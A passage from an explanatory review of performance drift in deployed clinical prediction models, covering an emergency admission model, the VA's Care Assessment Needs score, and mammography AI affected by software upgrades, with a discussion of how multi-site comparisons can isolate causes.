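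These records make the explanations of the SHAP values convincing, but they do not show which change lowered the AUC. The missing category may have deprived the model of useful information. The patients who stayed away, many of them with minor injuries, may instead have been the easiest to classify, in which case the AUC would have fallen even with perfect records. Doctors may also have changed their standards for admission, which would be conditional shift, and Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot formally detect it.

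The researchers could have tested some of these explanations with the same data. The hospital recorded COVID-19 diagnoses at discharge, so they could have calculated the AUC separately for patients with and without one. They could also have reweighted the earlier visits to match the lockdown's mix of ages, arrivals and complaints. If the AUC on the reweighted visits had also been about 0.826, the change in patients would have been enough to explain the drop.

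*From prediction to practice* describes the same problem in a model that predicts missed MRI appointments. The model's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in a live test, and the researchers partly attribute the drop to shifts in the data, including in the most influential feature, the reason for the appointment. That feature is a plausible cause, but a study of US veterans shows why such explanations need testing.

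### A risk score for US veterans

The Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate the risk that a patient will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year. They compared each veteran's December score with the outcome from the following March, and counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk. Precision, or positive predictive value, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

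The researchers found 19 inputs that had shifted substantially, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory tests. They named these as contributors to the drift, along with fewer deaths and hospital stays. Retraining the model on the 2016 data without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift, which suggests that those inputs were not the main cause.

Their yearly figures point to the falling outcome rate instead:

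| Score from December | Veterans with the outcome | Share of them flagged (recall) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 48% | 14.3% |

The score always flags a tenth of the veterans, so precision is recall times the outcome rate, divided by 0.1. With 2016's recall and 2020's outcome rate, precision would have been about 14.4%. So the lower outcome rate explains almost all of the fall in precision, and the model found high-risk veterans about as well as before.

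The cause of the fall in the outcome rate is less clear. The rate comes from hospital and death records that do not depend on the score. Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the pandemic, but the largest drop occurred between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. Most of the 90 days after December 2019 had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals in March 2020. Most of the shifts in the inputs came a year later, so they cannot explain that drop either.

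Doctors may also have used the score to prevent hospital stays. If so, outcomes should have fallen most among the flagged veterans. From 2018 to 2019, outcomes fell by about 15% in that group and by 24% among the others, so prevention is unlikely to be the main reason. The VA may have changed how it recorded hospital stays, or veterans may have gone elsewhere for treatment. The study does not test these explanations or check whether the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

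### Software upgrades in breast screening

Image classifiers can react to changes that doctors hardly notice. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program that decides which women to recall for further examination after a mammogram. The share of women it recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment. Adjusting the program's decision threshold lowered that share from 47.7% to 13.0%. The screening service had recalled 5.0%.

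*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a change in image characteristics can affect a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence. Here the upgrade is much more likely to be the cause, because cancer is unlikely to have become three times as common at the same moment. Raising the threshold reveals little about the cause, because a higher threshold lowers the recall rate whatever raised it. Merging the heart-rate codes was a more specific test, because it could help only if the codes were part of the problem.

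Mammogram image headers record the software version and processing settings. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, extracted these for 498 systems in the UK. They also compared two images of the same plastic test object, taken on the same machine before and after a software update. The later image had higher contrast, which a change in patients could not explain. One could test the effect on a classifier by processing the same women's raw X-ray data with both software versions, but hospitals rarely keep raw data for long.

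A newer case has no confirmed cause. In 2023, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography program at 12 London sites without letting it affect care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set its threshold with data from 2016. The program would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

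Equipment is one possible cause. In the older data, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. But the two scanners imaged different women, and the researchers report that the shift affected human readers too, which suggests that the women screened may also have changed. Comparing recall rates by scanner and software version within each site would help separate these causes.

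### What a single site can establish

Data from one hospital can show that a particular event harmed its classifier, as the Boston data largely do for the change of record system, but not how often such events occur or how much harm they do elsewhere. Studying several classifiers in one organisation helps only partly. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Their predicted risks became less accurate, and the decline was more strongly associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patients. For the system that warns of deteriorating patients, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for demographics, where zero means no association.

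Kopanitsa calls these results associations and does not claim to show how much of the loss each cause produced. A busy period, for instance, could both delay data entry and change how staff treat patients. The four systems are also not independent, because one change to the organisation's computers could affect all of them.

Comparing sites can rule out causes that affect all of them. Suppose a screening centre's recall rate rises from 5% to 15% after a software upgrade, while the rate at centres that kept the old software rises from 5% to 6%. The estimated effect of the upgrade is 9 percentage points, assuming their recall rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Such comparisons should often be possible in breast screening. Mackenzie and colleagues found two to six software versions in use at the same time on the Hologic machines that one physics department tested over 14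 years. The effect of the pandemic cannot be estimated this way, because it reached all hospitals within a short time.

Even a well-established effect on one classifier may not hold for another. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested several breast-cancer models on ultrasound data from the original and updated versions of the imaging software. Two models performed better on data from the updated version, and another performed worse.
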